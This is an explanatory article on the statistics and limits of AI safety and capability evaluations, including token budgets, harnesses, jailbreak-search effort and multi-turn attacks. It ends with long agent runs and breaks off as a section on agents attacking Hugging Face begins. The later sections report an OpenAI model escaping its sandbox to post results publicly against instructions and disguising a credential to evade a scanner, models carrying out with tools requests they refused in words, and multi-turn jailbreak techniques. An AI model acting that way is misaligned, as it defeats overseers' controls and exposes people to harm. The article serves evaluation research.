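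The newer checkpoint probably was better, but the evidence for this comes mostly from other tests. It completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. On its own, 3 successes against 0 is also weak evidence (p is about 0.21). Epoch AI also combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that the checkpoint Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger than the early one, which had been close to GPT-5.5.

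The same caution applies to two results for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's system card reported one success in ten attempts at the 32-step network, and UK AISI later reported three in ten. The two figures may come from different checkpoints or settings, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time.

Ten attempts provide more information if evaluators record how far each one got. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. The average reflects the difference between failing at step 3 and failing at step 30, which a count of passes does not. But the steps within an attempt are far from independent, so ten attempts cannot be treated as 320 trials.

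A non-significant result on Fisher's test does not show that there is no difference. *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how models adapt to a user's state of mind, counted 6 safety failures in 72 cases with one set of instructions and 1 in 72 without it. The p-value was 0.116, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points. Both a harmless effect and a serious one are consistent with that interval. The study calls the result "hypothesis-generating", which seems right. Correcting for the number of safety comparisons raised the p-value to 0.579. Pre-release assessments need the same correction, because a developer testing forty measures should expect about two of them to fall below 0.05 by chance.

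### What a pass is worth

Failures often aren't visible when they happen, although the discussion so far has assumed that they are. When they aren't, the value of a pass depends on how well the test detects them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises that whenever a study reports no side effects, they ask how thorough its detection methods were, how many patients it followed and for how long.

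Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has a problem even though it passed a test. If 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous problem, the prior probability is 10%. A test with 60% sensitivity catches 60 of the 100 and passes the other 40. If it also raises a false alarm for 5% of the 900 sound models, 855 of them pass. Of the 895 models that pass, 40 have the problem, or about 4.5%, so a pass cuts the probability of a problem by a little more than half. With 95% sensitivity and the same false alarm rate, only 5 bad models would pass, and the remaining probability would be about 0.6%.

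The prior matters just as much. If half of all models had the problem, as one might fear for a completely new kind of system, a model that passed the weaker test would still have about a 30% chance of having it. Evaluators have to estimate the prior from earlier models and from how much has changed, and two careful people can choose different values.

When failures are random, sensitivity depends on the number of trials. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 60% chance of failing at least once in 92 trials, and a 95% chance in 299. These figures come from the zero-failure formula, solved for the chance of seeing a failure instead of the failure rate. The formula holds only if every trial could trigger the failure. If the dangerous behaviour needs a tool that the harness lacks, or a kind of request that nobody thought of, sensitivity is zero however many trials are run.

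Repeating a test therefore helps less than it seems to. Two independent passes on the test with 60% sensitivity would lower the probability of a problem from 10% to about 1.9%. But if the test missed the problem because of how it was built, a repeat will miss it too, and the second pass adds no evidence. A different test with the same sensitivity would usually be more informative than a repeat.

Short tests rarely come with a measured sensitivity. In principle, an evaluator can measure it by planting a known problem in a copy of the model, having colleagues run the test without telling them about it, and counting how often they find the problem. Doing this well requires building and testing several flawed models, which would take up most of a one-week window, so it makes more sense to do it between releases. It would still cover only the kinds of problem that the evaluator knew how to plant.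 Without such a measurement, the 60% and 95% above are assumptions, and a reader of a system card can't tell which is closer to the truth.

### When tasks come in clusters

SecureBio's virology test of GPT-5.5 collected more than 3,000 answers, but to only 322 questions. Repeating the questions gives a precise estimate of how well the model does on them, but much less information about how well it would do on other questions.

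*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-3, builds on this distinction. In ExecutiveGov's summary, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider population of similar questions. A release decision nearly always concerns generalized accuracy, because users will ask questions that are not in the benchmark.

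Questions also tend to come in families, for example ten questions about one scientific paper or ten hacking tasks built around the same kind of flaw. A model that gets one right is more likely to get the others right. Statisticians correct for this with a design effect of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions in each family and r is the correlation between results within a family. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions in 20 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, so the 200 questions carry about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the error bars should be nearly twice as wide as they would be if all 200 were independent.

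A few tasks can also account for most of the uncertainty. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the same coding agent on each of 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Repeating only those 16 would have been more informative than repeating all 32. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one agent led another by an average of 0.054 on a family of tasks, but a single task had contributed an advantage of 0.300. A reader who saw only the averages might have mistaken this for a general improvement.

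The tasks that matter most for dangerous capabilities are often the fewest, since long and realistic tasks are expensive to build. UK AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, and its figures for long tasks are based on only six that take an expert eight hours or more. It calculated error bars from 1,000 random resamples of its results, resampling the tasks as well as the runs within each task. This is better than resampling runs alone, because the error bars then reflect the chance that a different six tasks would have been easier or harder. But it can't show how models would have done on tasks outside the collection.

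The problem also arises between evaluators. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected 71 quantitative results about AI progress and found that 52 came from a single METR programme. Those 52 results share tasks and methods, so an error in the method could affect all of them. Costa points out that they are not 52 independent replications.

### Sequential tests and hierarchical models

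Evaluators can often stop early by using a sequential test, in which they check the evidence after every trial and stop as soon as it is strong enough under a rule fixed beforehand. The classic version compares two hypotheses, for example that a model fails 10% of the time and that it fails only 1% of the time. Suppose the evaluators will accept a 5% risk of error in each direction. They start with a score of 1, then multiply it by 10 (10% ÷ 1%) after each failure and by about 0.91 (90% ÷ 99%) after each clean trial. They accept the 10% rate if the score reaches 19 and the 1% rate if it drops to 1/19.

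If the model never fails, this test ends after 31 trials. If it fails twice within the first 19, the test ends at the second failure. A conventional test with the same error limits would need 61 trials, so stopping early can cut the number by about half. The method assumes that the trials are independent and that nobody changes the stopping rule midway. Evaluators who stop when the results look good, and then report an ordinary confidence interval, will be wrong more often than the interval implies. A test that stops early may also have all of its trials in one session. And 31 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate of 10% but not 9%, so establishing a rate of one in a million would still take three million trials.

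A related method, adaptive testing, chooses each question based on earlier answers, as some school exams do. Costa cites work in which it reduced the cost of evaluation, but also simulations in which small or clustered samples of models made the rankings unstable.

Hierarchical models tackle the grouping of data directly. Evan Miller made the case for routine error bars on AI evaluations in 2024, and the NIST document goes further. It uses generalized linear mixed models, which describe the chance of success on each trial with an equation such as:

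log-odds of success = overall ability + ease of this question + effect of this session

The evaluator uses a statistical model in which the question effects come from one distribution and the session effects from another, and estimates how wide each distribution is. The estimate for each question or session therefore uses results from the others as well as its own. For example, if the system fails both attempts at one question but usually succeeds at similar ones, its estimated chance of success on that question is above zero.

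Keller and colleagues tried a mixed-effects model on real and simulated benchmark data and compared it with the usual practice of averaging the scores. They report that the model also shows which questions are hard and how much of the variation comes from each source. That would be useful when time is short, because an evaluator who learns that most of the uncertainty comes from the questions should write more questions rather than repeat the existing ones. Military testers use the same kind of model for systems they can observe on only a few days. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that even the simplest version allows for day-to-day deviations while letting testers generalise beyond the days they observed.

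This model requires more assumptions. Its equation has to be roughly right, and the questions and sessions have to resemble a random sample of those that matter. With only two or three sessions, the data give little information about how much sessions vary, so the answer depends heavily on what the analyst assumed at the start. With one session, the model can't separate the effect of that particular session from the system's ability.

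### Extrapolating from the tail

To study very rare failures, some researchers estimate the small probability that a prompt will produce a harmful answer, even if it has never produced one. They can do this by running the prompt many times or, with enough access, by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to words. If 10,000 prompts each have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one will do so is still about 63%.

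Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used these probabilities to forecast the worst prompt in a large deployment from a small test. They ranked the test prompts by their probability p of producing the harmful answer and looked at the top ten. According to extreme value theory, −ln p should shrink by a constant factor, far enough into the tail, each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the most dangerous 1 in 100 prompts have a p of at least 0.1%, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 at least 1%, then −ln p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or to two-thirds of its value. Two more tenfold increases bring it to about 2.0, so the forecast for the worst 1 in 100,000 is a probability of about 13%, although no test prompt came close to that.

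The researchers tested such forecasts on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that sought instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, their forecasts for the single worst prompt underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but 900 trials without a failure would have given only an upper limit on the failure rate.

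The forecast depends on later prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers, as a determined attacker would. The method also relies on ten data points, and the researchers checked it only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. They expect it to work at larger scales, but nobody has verified that against billions of real queries.

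*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) sets a lower bound on a related quantity, the number of answers a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. The method is designed to give a bound that holds for a chosen share of new prompts, such as 90%. A developer could use the bound to decide which prompts need stronger checks.

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate the rate of a rare failure by first making it common. Safety training changes the probability of each next word. Their method reverses that change and exaggerates the reversal until the model fails often enough to count. It then uses the word probabilities in the failed answers to calculate how quickly the failure rate falls as the probabilities return to those of the real model. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With up to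 about 1,000 labelled runs and a scan that needs no labels, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

The tests used versions of a small model, and each estimate concerns a failure that the researchers had already defined. The method also needs the model's complete word probabilities from before and after its safety training. Developers and anyone studying a model with published weights have these. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a closed model does not, so the developer would have to run the method itself or give the evaluator much deeper access.

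## How much does the result depend on the effort put into the test?

The error bars on a success rate apply only to the setup the evaluator used. If the same model gets better tools or ten times as many tokens, its success rate may move far outside those error bars.

### From a plain prompt to further training

Evaluators usually begin elicitation with whatever is cheapest. Suppose one of them wants to know whether a model can solve a "capture-the-flag" puzzle, in which the solver breaks into a practice program and retrieves a hidden string. The work might go like this:

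1. The evaluator describes the puzzle in a plain prompt and asks for the string. The model can only reason about the program, so it will probably fail.
2. The evaluator improves the prompt, for instance by clearing up an ambiguity or rewording a request that the model refused.
3. The evaluator adds tools and a harness. The model can now run commands, read the error messages and keep notes.
4. The model gets more attempts, because one of them may happen to start in the right direction.
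5. Each attempt gets more computing, so the model can carry on after its first few ideas have failed.
6. The developer or the evaluator trains the model further on similar puzzles.

A test lasting a few days usually stops well before the end of this list. A team with a finished harness can reach the fourth step quickly but has little time to adapt the harness to the new model. Further training is often impossible however long the test lasts. Charnock and colleagues place it in the deepest of three levels of model access and report that outside evaluators often get only the shallowest, which lets them send prompts and read the answers.

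A score from an unfinished sequence is therefore a lower limit on capability. Someone can still get the model to do whatever it did with a simple harness, and at the next step it may succeed at a task it failed before.

This holds only if the score reflects a general ability. Evaluators who adjust their prompts until the model passes a particular set of questions may end up with prompts that work only on those questions. In its *Best Practice* for automated tests, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to refine their setup on 70–80% of the questions and report results only from the 20–30% they held back. With a benchmark of 100 questions, this leaves 20 to 30 for the published result, which increases the sampling error.

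### How scores change with the budget

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI measured how much the fifth step matters. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the harness told the model whether its answer was correct, and in the other it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended if it kept giving the same one.

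For most of the benchmarks, the score at a budget of t tokens is:

score(t) = attempts with a correct answer by t tokens ÷ all attempts

One long run therefore also gives the score at every smaller budget. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from raising the usual published budget to the largest one in the study. Where published budgets varied, the gain is measured from the highest.

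| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

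The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. HealthBench shows the clearest early plateau, with all six models' scores levelling off within the usual budget.

McFadyen and colleagues called a curve flat if it was rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the token budget. For example, a model that scores 50% at 5 million tokens and 51% at 10 million is gaining 1 ÷ log₁₀2, or about 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so its curve is not flat. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when testing stopped. The gain in the table looks small because the budget grew by only 37%. At the same pace, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points.

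Hacking tasks showed the same pattern. In earlier UK AISI data on 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the 32-step network attack, three of five models were still getting further at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one.

Until late 2025, a small token budget had little effect on the results of hacking tests, because models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. UK AISI and Irregular reported the change in March 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. When UK AISI raised its limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, models solved about 8% of its tasks for the first time. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. If a doubling adds 4 percentage points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million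 tokens adds about 17 points and may cost up to twenty times as much.

The 50-million limit is still affordable for a release test. Attempts with that limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so five attempts at each of 71 puzzles would cost about $3,550. Limits on how fast outside testers may send requests are probably a bigger obstacle than cost.

A fixed token budget also lowers scores most on the longest tasks. In *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI reports that no model completed the 32-step attack, about 20 hours' work for an expert, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 10 million would probably have recorded a hundred failures in a hundred attempts, and the extra trials would have narrowed the error bars without correcting the underestimate of what the models can do.

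For the same reason, the token budget affects estimates of a model's time horizon. UK AISI uses a stricter version than METR's, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, this rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when UK AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest puzzle in UK AISI's collection takes 12 hours. But The Decoder reports a similar effect in work by Lyptus Research, which estimated a hacking horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

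Newer models generally gain more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently, though their token savings were less regular. A budget that was large enough for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's. A developer who uses the old limit to keep scores comparable will underestimate how much the model has improved.

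Extra tokens seem to help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that a model has stopped solving additional tasks. Even then, the model may only have reached the limit of what it can do with that particular harness.

### One model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model learns unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. It measures reasoning rather than safety, but it allows an unusually clean comparison of harnesses. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for the model on the same day in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

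These best results for each harness came from different reasoning settings. With both harnesses at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the difference. With reasoning off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

The harnesses differ in what they retain from earlier work. The Standard harness keeps only the notes Astra saves. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

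OpenAI had identified the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

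The higher Astra score also cost less to obtain, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. More computing would have helped less than fixing the harness.

ARC Prize considers both scores valid, but for different purposes. The Standard harness compares companies' models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Comparisons that mix the two are misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which only Astra used the Provider Adapter. With both models in the Standard harness, the comparison would have been 62.7% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol.

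For dangerous capabilities, the score from the better harness is usually more relevant, because an attacker has no reason to use a neutral one. The gap between harnesses on puzzle games doesn't show how large the gap would be for hacking or biology. In software engineering, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the widest gap in late 2024, when the best outside-built harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal one. The gap has since narrowed, possibly because the benchmark had become too easy to show differences between harnesses.

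### Safeguards and expert hours

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that bypasses a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. When testers say they found none, they mean they found none in the hours they spent looking. UK AISI has found one in every system it has tested, so it is more useful to ask how long the search took than whether one exists.

According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time UK AISI's testers needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, between two models released six months apart. Safeguards can therefore improve a great deal and still fail within a working day. UK AISI reports rising times only for certain models and kinds of request, so the figure does not describe the whole industry.

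Testers can treat hours without a bypass much like trials without a failure. Suppose, as a simplification, that they have the same chance of finding a bypass in every hour. If finding one takes T hours on average, the probability of finding none in h hours is e^(−h/T). A safeguard that lasts ten hours on average would survive a five-hour test about 61% of the time. To be 95% confident that the average is at least ten hours, testers would have to search for 30 hours without finding a bypass.

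In practice the chance isn't constant, because testers learn as they go and may arrive with methods that worked on the previous model. An hour from someone who has broken ten such systems is also worth more than an hour from a beginner. Expert hours are therefore a rough measure of effort, and using them to compare two models is fair only if similar people tested both with similar access.

Testers can also express the effort in money. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models by what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or hacking attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the costs for the four models differed more than a hundredfold. A dollar figure makes the limits of the result clear, since $14,000 would deter most curious individuals but not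 a criminal group expecting to steal millions.

### Effort that matches the threat

More elicitation can also mislead, because ordinary users will not put in the same effort. UK AISI stressed that results from its controlled tests of GPT-5.5 do not necessarily reflect what the public can get from the model, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

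Some of the gains in the budget studies depend on help that a user may not have. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model got feedback on whether it was right, and only 9.3 when it didn't. A hacker usually finds out whether an attack worked, but someone asking for expert advice often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. McFadyen and colleagues also counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models would find a good answer and then replace it with a worse one.

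The International Network defines elicitation as bringing out a capability to the level relevant to the question, which need not be the highest level possible. If the concern is a lone amateur, evaluators should test the public version on a modest budget, with its safeguards on. If the concern is a well-funded group, evaluators should remove the model's refusals, use the best harness available and allow a large budget. They should also train the model further if attackers could obtain its weights and do the same.

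This objection is weaker for hacking than it appears, because a budget that looks extreme in a benchmark table may cost an attacker very little. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and one works, a success costs $100, which almost anyone can afford. Token prices also tend to fall, so an attack that only a wealthy group can afford at release may become cheap later.

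When time is short, it makes sense to run the high-effort test first. If the model fails with the best harness and a large budget, it would probably fail with less, so the result applies to weaker attackers too. If it succeeds, the record of when each attempt succeeded already shows how it would have done on a smaller budget. A low-effort test that finds nothing doesn't show whether stronger attackers would succeed.

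### What a null result has to state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers chemical and biological benchmarks, and it is used to grade how well a developer reports a test rather than how good the test was. A developer could therefore meet the standard with a weak test, but readers would be able to see that the test was weak.

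Several of the reporting requirements set by McCaslin and colleagues concern effort. A report should give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation techniques and the number of runs. It should state what result would "rule out" the capability being tested, and include results under other test conditions. It should also say what evidence would prove the developer's conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance. Finally, it should say how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation.

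The standard's summary checklist has no separate entry for token budgets, and it does not cover expert attacks on safeguards. UK AISI wants evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. Taken together, these proposals suggest that a usable null result needs at least the following:

- The budget for each attempt, and whether the score was still rising when the attempts ended.
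- The number of attempts at each task, and whether the model could submit more than one answer or learn whether it was right.
- The harness, including its tools and what it let the model remember.
- For safeguards, the hours that experts spent, their experience and the access they had.

A reader can conclude almost nothing from "The model could not complete the attack." The statement "The model failed all ten attempts with 100 million tokens each, and had stopped making progress by 40 million" would be much stronger and would add only one line to a system card.

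Some details could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave them out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement alongside the results.

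## What do short conversations and short runs miss?

A test that ends after one reply misses what can happen in longer conversations and runs. A larger token budget gives a model more chances to solve a task, and more chances to do something it shouldn't. Its behaviour can also change along the way, because each reply depends on the whole conversation so far, including the model's own earlier concessions. Users reword requests that the model refused. Agents meet obstacles, such as a missing permission, and build later steps on earlier mistakes. Some products keep notes between sessions, so what a user wrote on Monday can affect an answer on Friday.

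### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of taking a harmful action at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one harmful action in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An evaluator who stops the agent after five steps has only about a 5% chance of seeing one. Even after ten such runs, the evaluator would still have about a 60% chance of having seen no harmful action.

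Real steps are not independent, so the share of long runs that contain a harmful action can be higher or lower than independence would imply. Suppose the agent takes harmful actions only when it is stuck, it gets stuck in one run out of ten, and the risk in those runs is 10% per step. The average risk is still 1% per step, but only about 10% of 100-step runs now contain a harmful action, and those runs contain about ten each. An evaluator whose tasks all happened to be solvable would see no harmful actions.

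The risk per step can also grow as a run gets longer. If it is 0.1% for the first 50 steps and 3% after that, about 79% of 100-step runs will contain a harmful action. Extrapolating from the first 50 steps would give about 10%. Only long runs can show whether a model's risk per step stays constant or grows.

### The same request, fifty replies later

Conversations are easier to study than agent runs, because the evaluator can keep the request fixed and vary only the length. Salmani and Lewis (2026) did this in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, using three models that anyone can download and two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for help with building a weapon. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for an answer. Another model, Llama Guard, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

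The short-conversation test generated two versions of every message, which produced 2,048 different conversations by the sixth reply. It was run ten times for each model and request. The long-conversation test followed 2,500 separate conversations per model and request up to the 51st reply. The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard labelled safe.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
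|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

All three models would have scored 100% on the weapon request if tested with a single prompt. At least two-thirds of each decline had happened by the sixth reply, so an evaluator who can't run a test of fifty replies would still learn a lot from six.

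The simulated users' messages generally became less harmful as the conversations went on, while the models' replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that a reply depends on the whole conversation so far, not just the latest message. Once a model has partly complied, that reply becomes part of the text it is continuing. They add that Llama Guard can rate a message as safe even when it still serves the harmful goal.

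The study also used only two requests and one automated judge, Llama Guard, with no human check on the labels. If Llama Guard is more likely to flag the same reply when it comes late in a harmful conversation, the true decline is smaller than the one in the table. Each model's attacker was a copy of itself, so more capable models faced more capable attackers, and the figures are a poor basis for ranking the three.

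### Cisco's comparison of fifteen closed models

The largest comparison of the commercial models that most people use comes from Cisco, a networking and security company. It tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with 30,090 single prompts, and then with 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations. Below are some of the success rates, taken from Cisco and from SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

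| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

Eight of the 15 models differed by more than 15 percentage points between the single-prompt and multi-turn tests. All three of Amazon's Nova models did better in the multi-turn test. A company choosing by single prompts would have strongly preferred GPT-5.4 to Nova 2 Lite, even though Nova 2 Lite did best of all the models in the multi-turn test, with the lowest rate.

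Sampling error is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Cisco held about 97 conversations per model, with roughly five attacks in each. For a 25% success rate, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 points if all the attacks were independent, and about 9 points if the attacks in a conversation always succeeded or failed together. The smaller differences are less certain, and chance could account for much of the range among Anthropic's models, from 11% to 16% in the multi-turn test.

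The gaps probably have causes besides length. The most successful single prompts used tricks such as posing as another AI system, while the conversations relied on role-play, gradual escalation and splitting a forbidden task into innocent parts. A model could be weak against one kind of trick and strong against another at any length. Settings also matter, since the multi-turn success rate fell from 88% to 43% when Cisco turned on Grok's reasoning mode and repeated the same attacks.

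Cisco has a commercial interest in these results. It concludes that companies need protection outside the model, and it sells a product, AI Defense, that provides it. Salmani and Lewis, who work at a university, independently found that refusals weaken as a conversation continues, so the general warning doesn't depend on Cisco's data alone. But they tested no closed models, and none of the models they tested became safer as conversations got longer. Cisco's data remain the main evidence for the claim that longer tests change the ranking of leading models, and a replication by a group without a commercial interest would be valuable.

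### Grading a whole conversation

Anthropic now recommends multi-turn tests as well. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) covers behavioural tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. It warns that a model "that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

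According to Business Standard, Anthropic prefers to have a second AI model play the user and react to each answer, because a script written in advance can't be adjusted to what the tested model says. In one of its examples, the user says that a recently widowed relative wants to find a financially secure partner. Each of the user's questions sounds harmless, but together they amount to a plan for a romance scam. A grader who reads the replies one at a time could pass all of them, so Anthropic has the grader read the whole conversation and fails the model if any reply was inappropriate.

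This rule suits the problem, since a person who gets dangerous instructions in the ninth reply has them regardless of the eight refusals before. But it makes scores depend on the length of the conversation. A model with a constant 3% chance of giving a bad reply would fail 26% of ten-reply conversations and 46% of twenty-reply ones. An automated grader that wrongly flags 1% of good replies would likewise fail about 18% of faultless twenty-reply conversations. Developers who use the rule should therefore publish the length of the conversations and the failure rate at each reply.

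On its own, the rule would also favour a model that refuses everything. Anthropic wants tests to count unnecessary refusals too, and points out that declining every question about suicide fails a person in crisis.

Evaluators can now test longer conversations without building simulated users from scratch. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) is a free tool that runs multi-turn audits automatically. It adds 70 scenarios to the first version, along with measures to make it harder for a model to recognise the test. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test for AI companions, generates 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven, so evaluators can compare the same scenarios at different lengths.

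Simulated attackers are less useful for studying harms that develop without an attacker. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) points out that tests over several turns often assume a malicious user, whereas overreliance and unhealthy attachment grow out of repeated ordinary use. Salmani and Lewis mention two reported suicides by users who had talked intensively with companion chatbots for weeks or months, and they stress that such accounts don't establish a cause. An evaluator can simulate six weeks of chats in an afternoon and carry the model's memory from one chat to the next. But a simulated user can't become dependent on the model, so measuring dependence requires real people and months of observation.

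### Agents that work for hours

An agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable, because it also acts through software tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and found that they would refuse a request in words and then carry it out with a tool. In the worst cases, models carried out 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. Even a long chat test is therefore a poor substitute for watching the agent use its tools.

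Tests with tools can still be too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had gone through OpenAI's existing evaluations, but when a limited number of staff began to use it under monitoring, it did things that those evaluations had not captured. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal channel. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had met the same barrier and given up, so a test that ended at the first obstacle would have shown no difference between the new model and the earlier ones.

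In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI's approval system checked actions one at a time, and each action could look acceptable even though the whole sequence was not. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions during long runs, a fault that hardly appears in short ones.

OpenAI suspended access to the model, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and built a monitor that reviews the entire run and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

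This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives no figures for the improvement. The replay also tested the safeguards on situations OpenAI already knew about, which are easier to catch than new ones. The account is still useful evidence about short tests, because a developer has little reason to exaggerate what its own evaluations missed.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

A week before OpenAI published that account, agents in one of its evaluations attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed how the agents came to do this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

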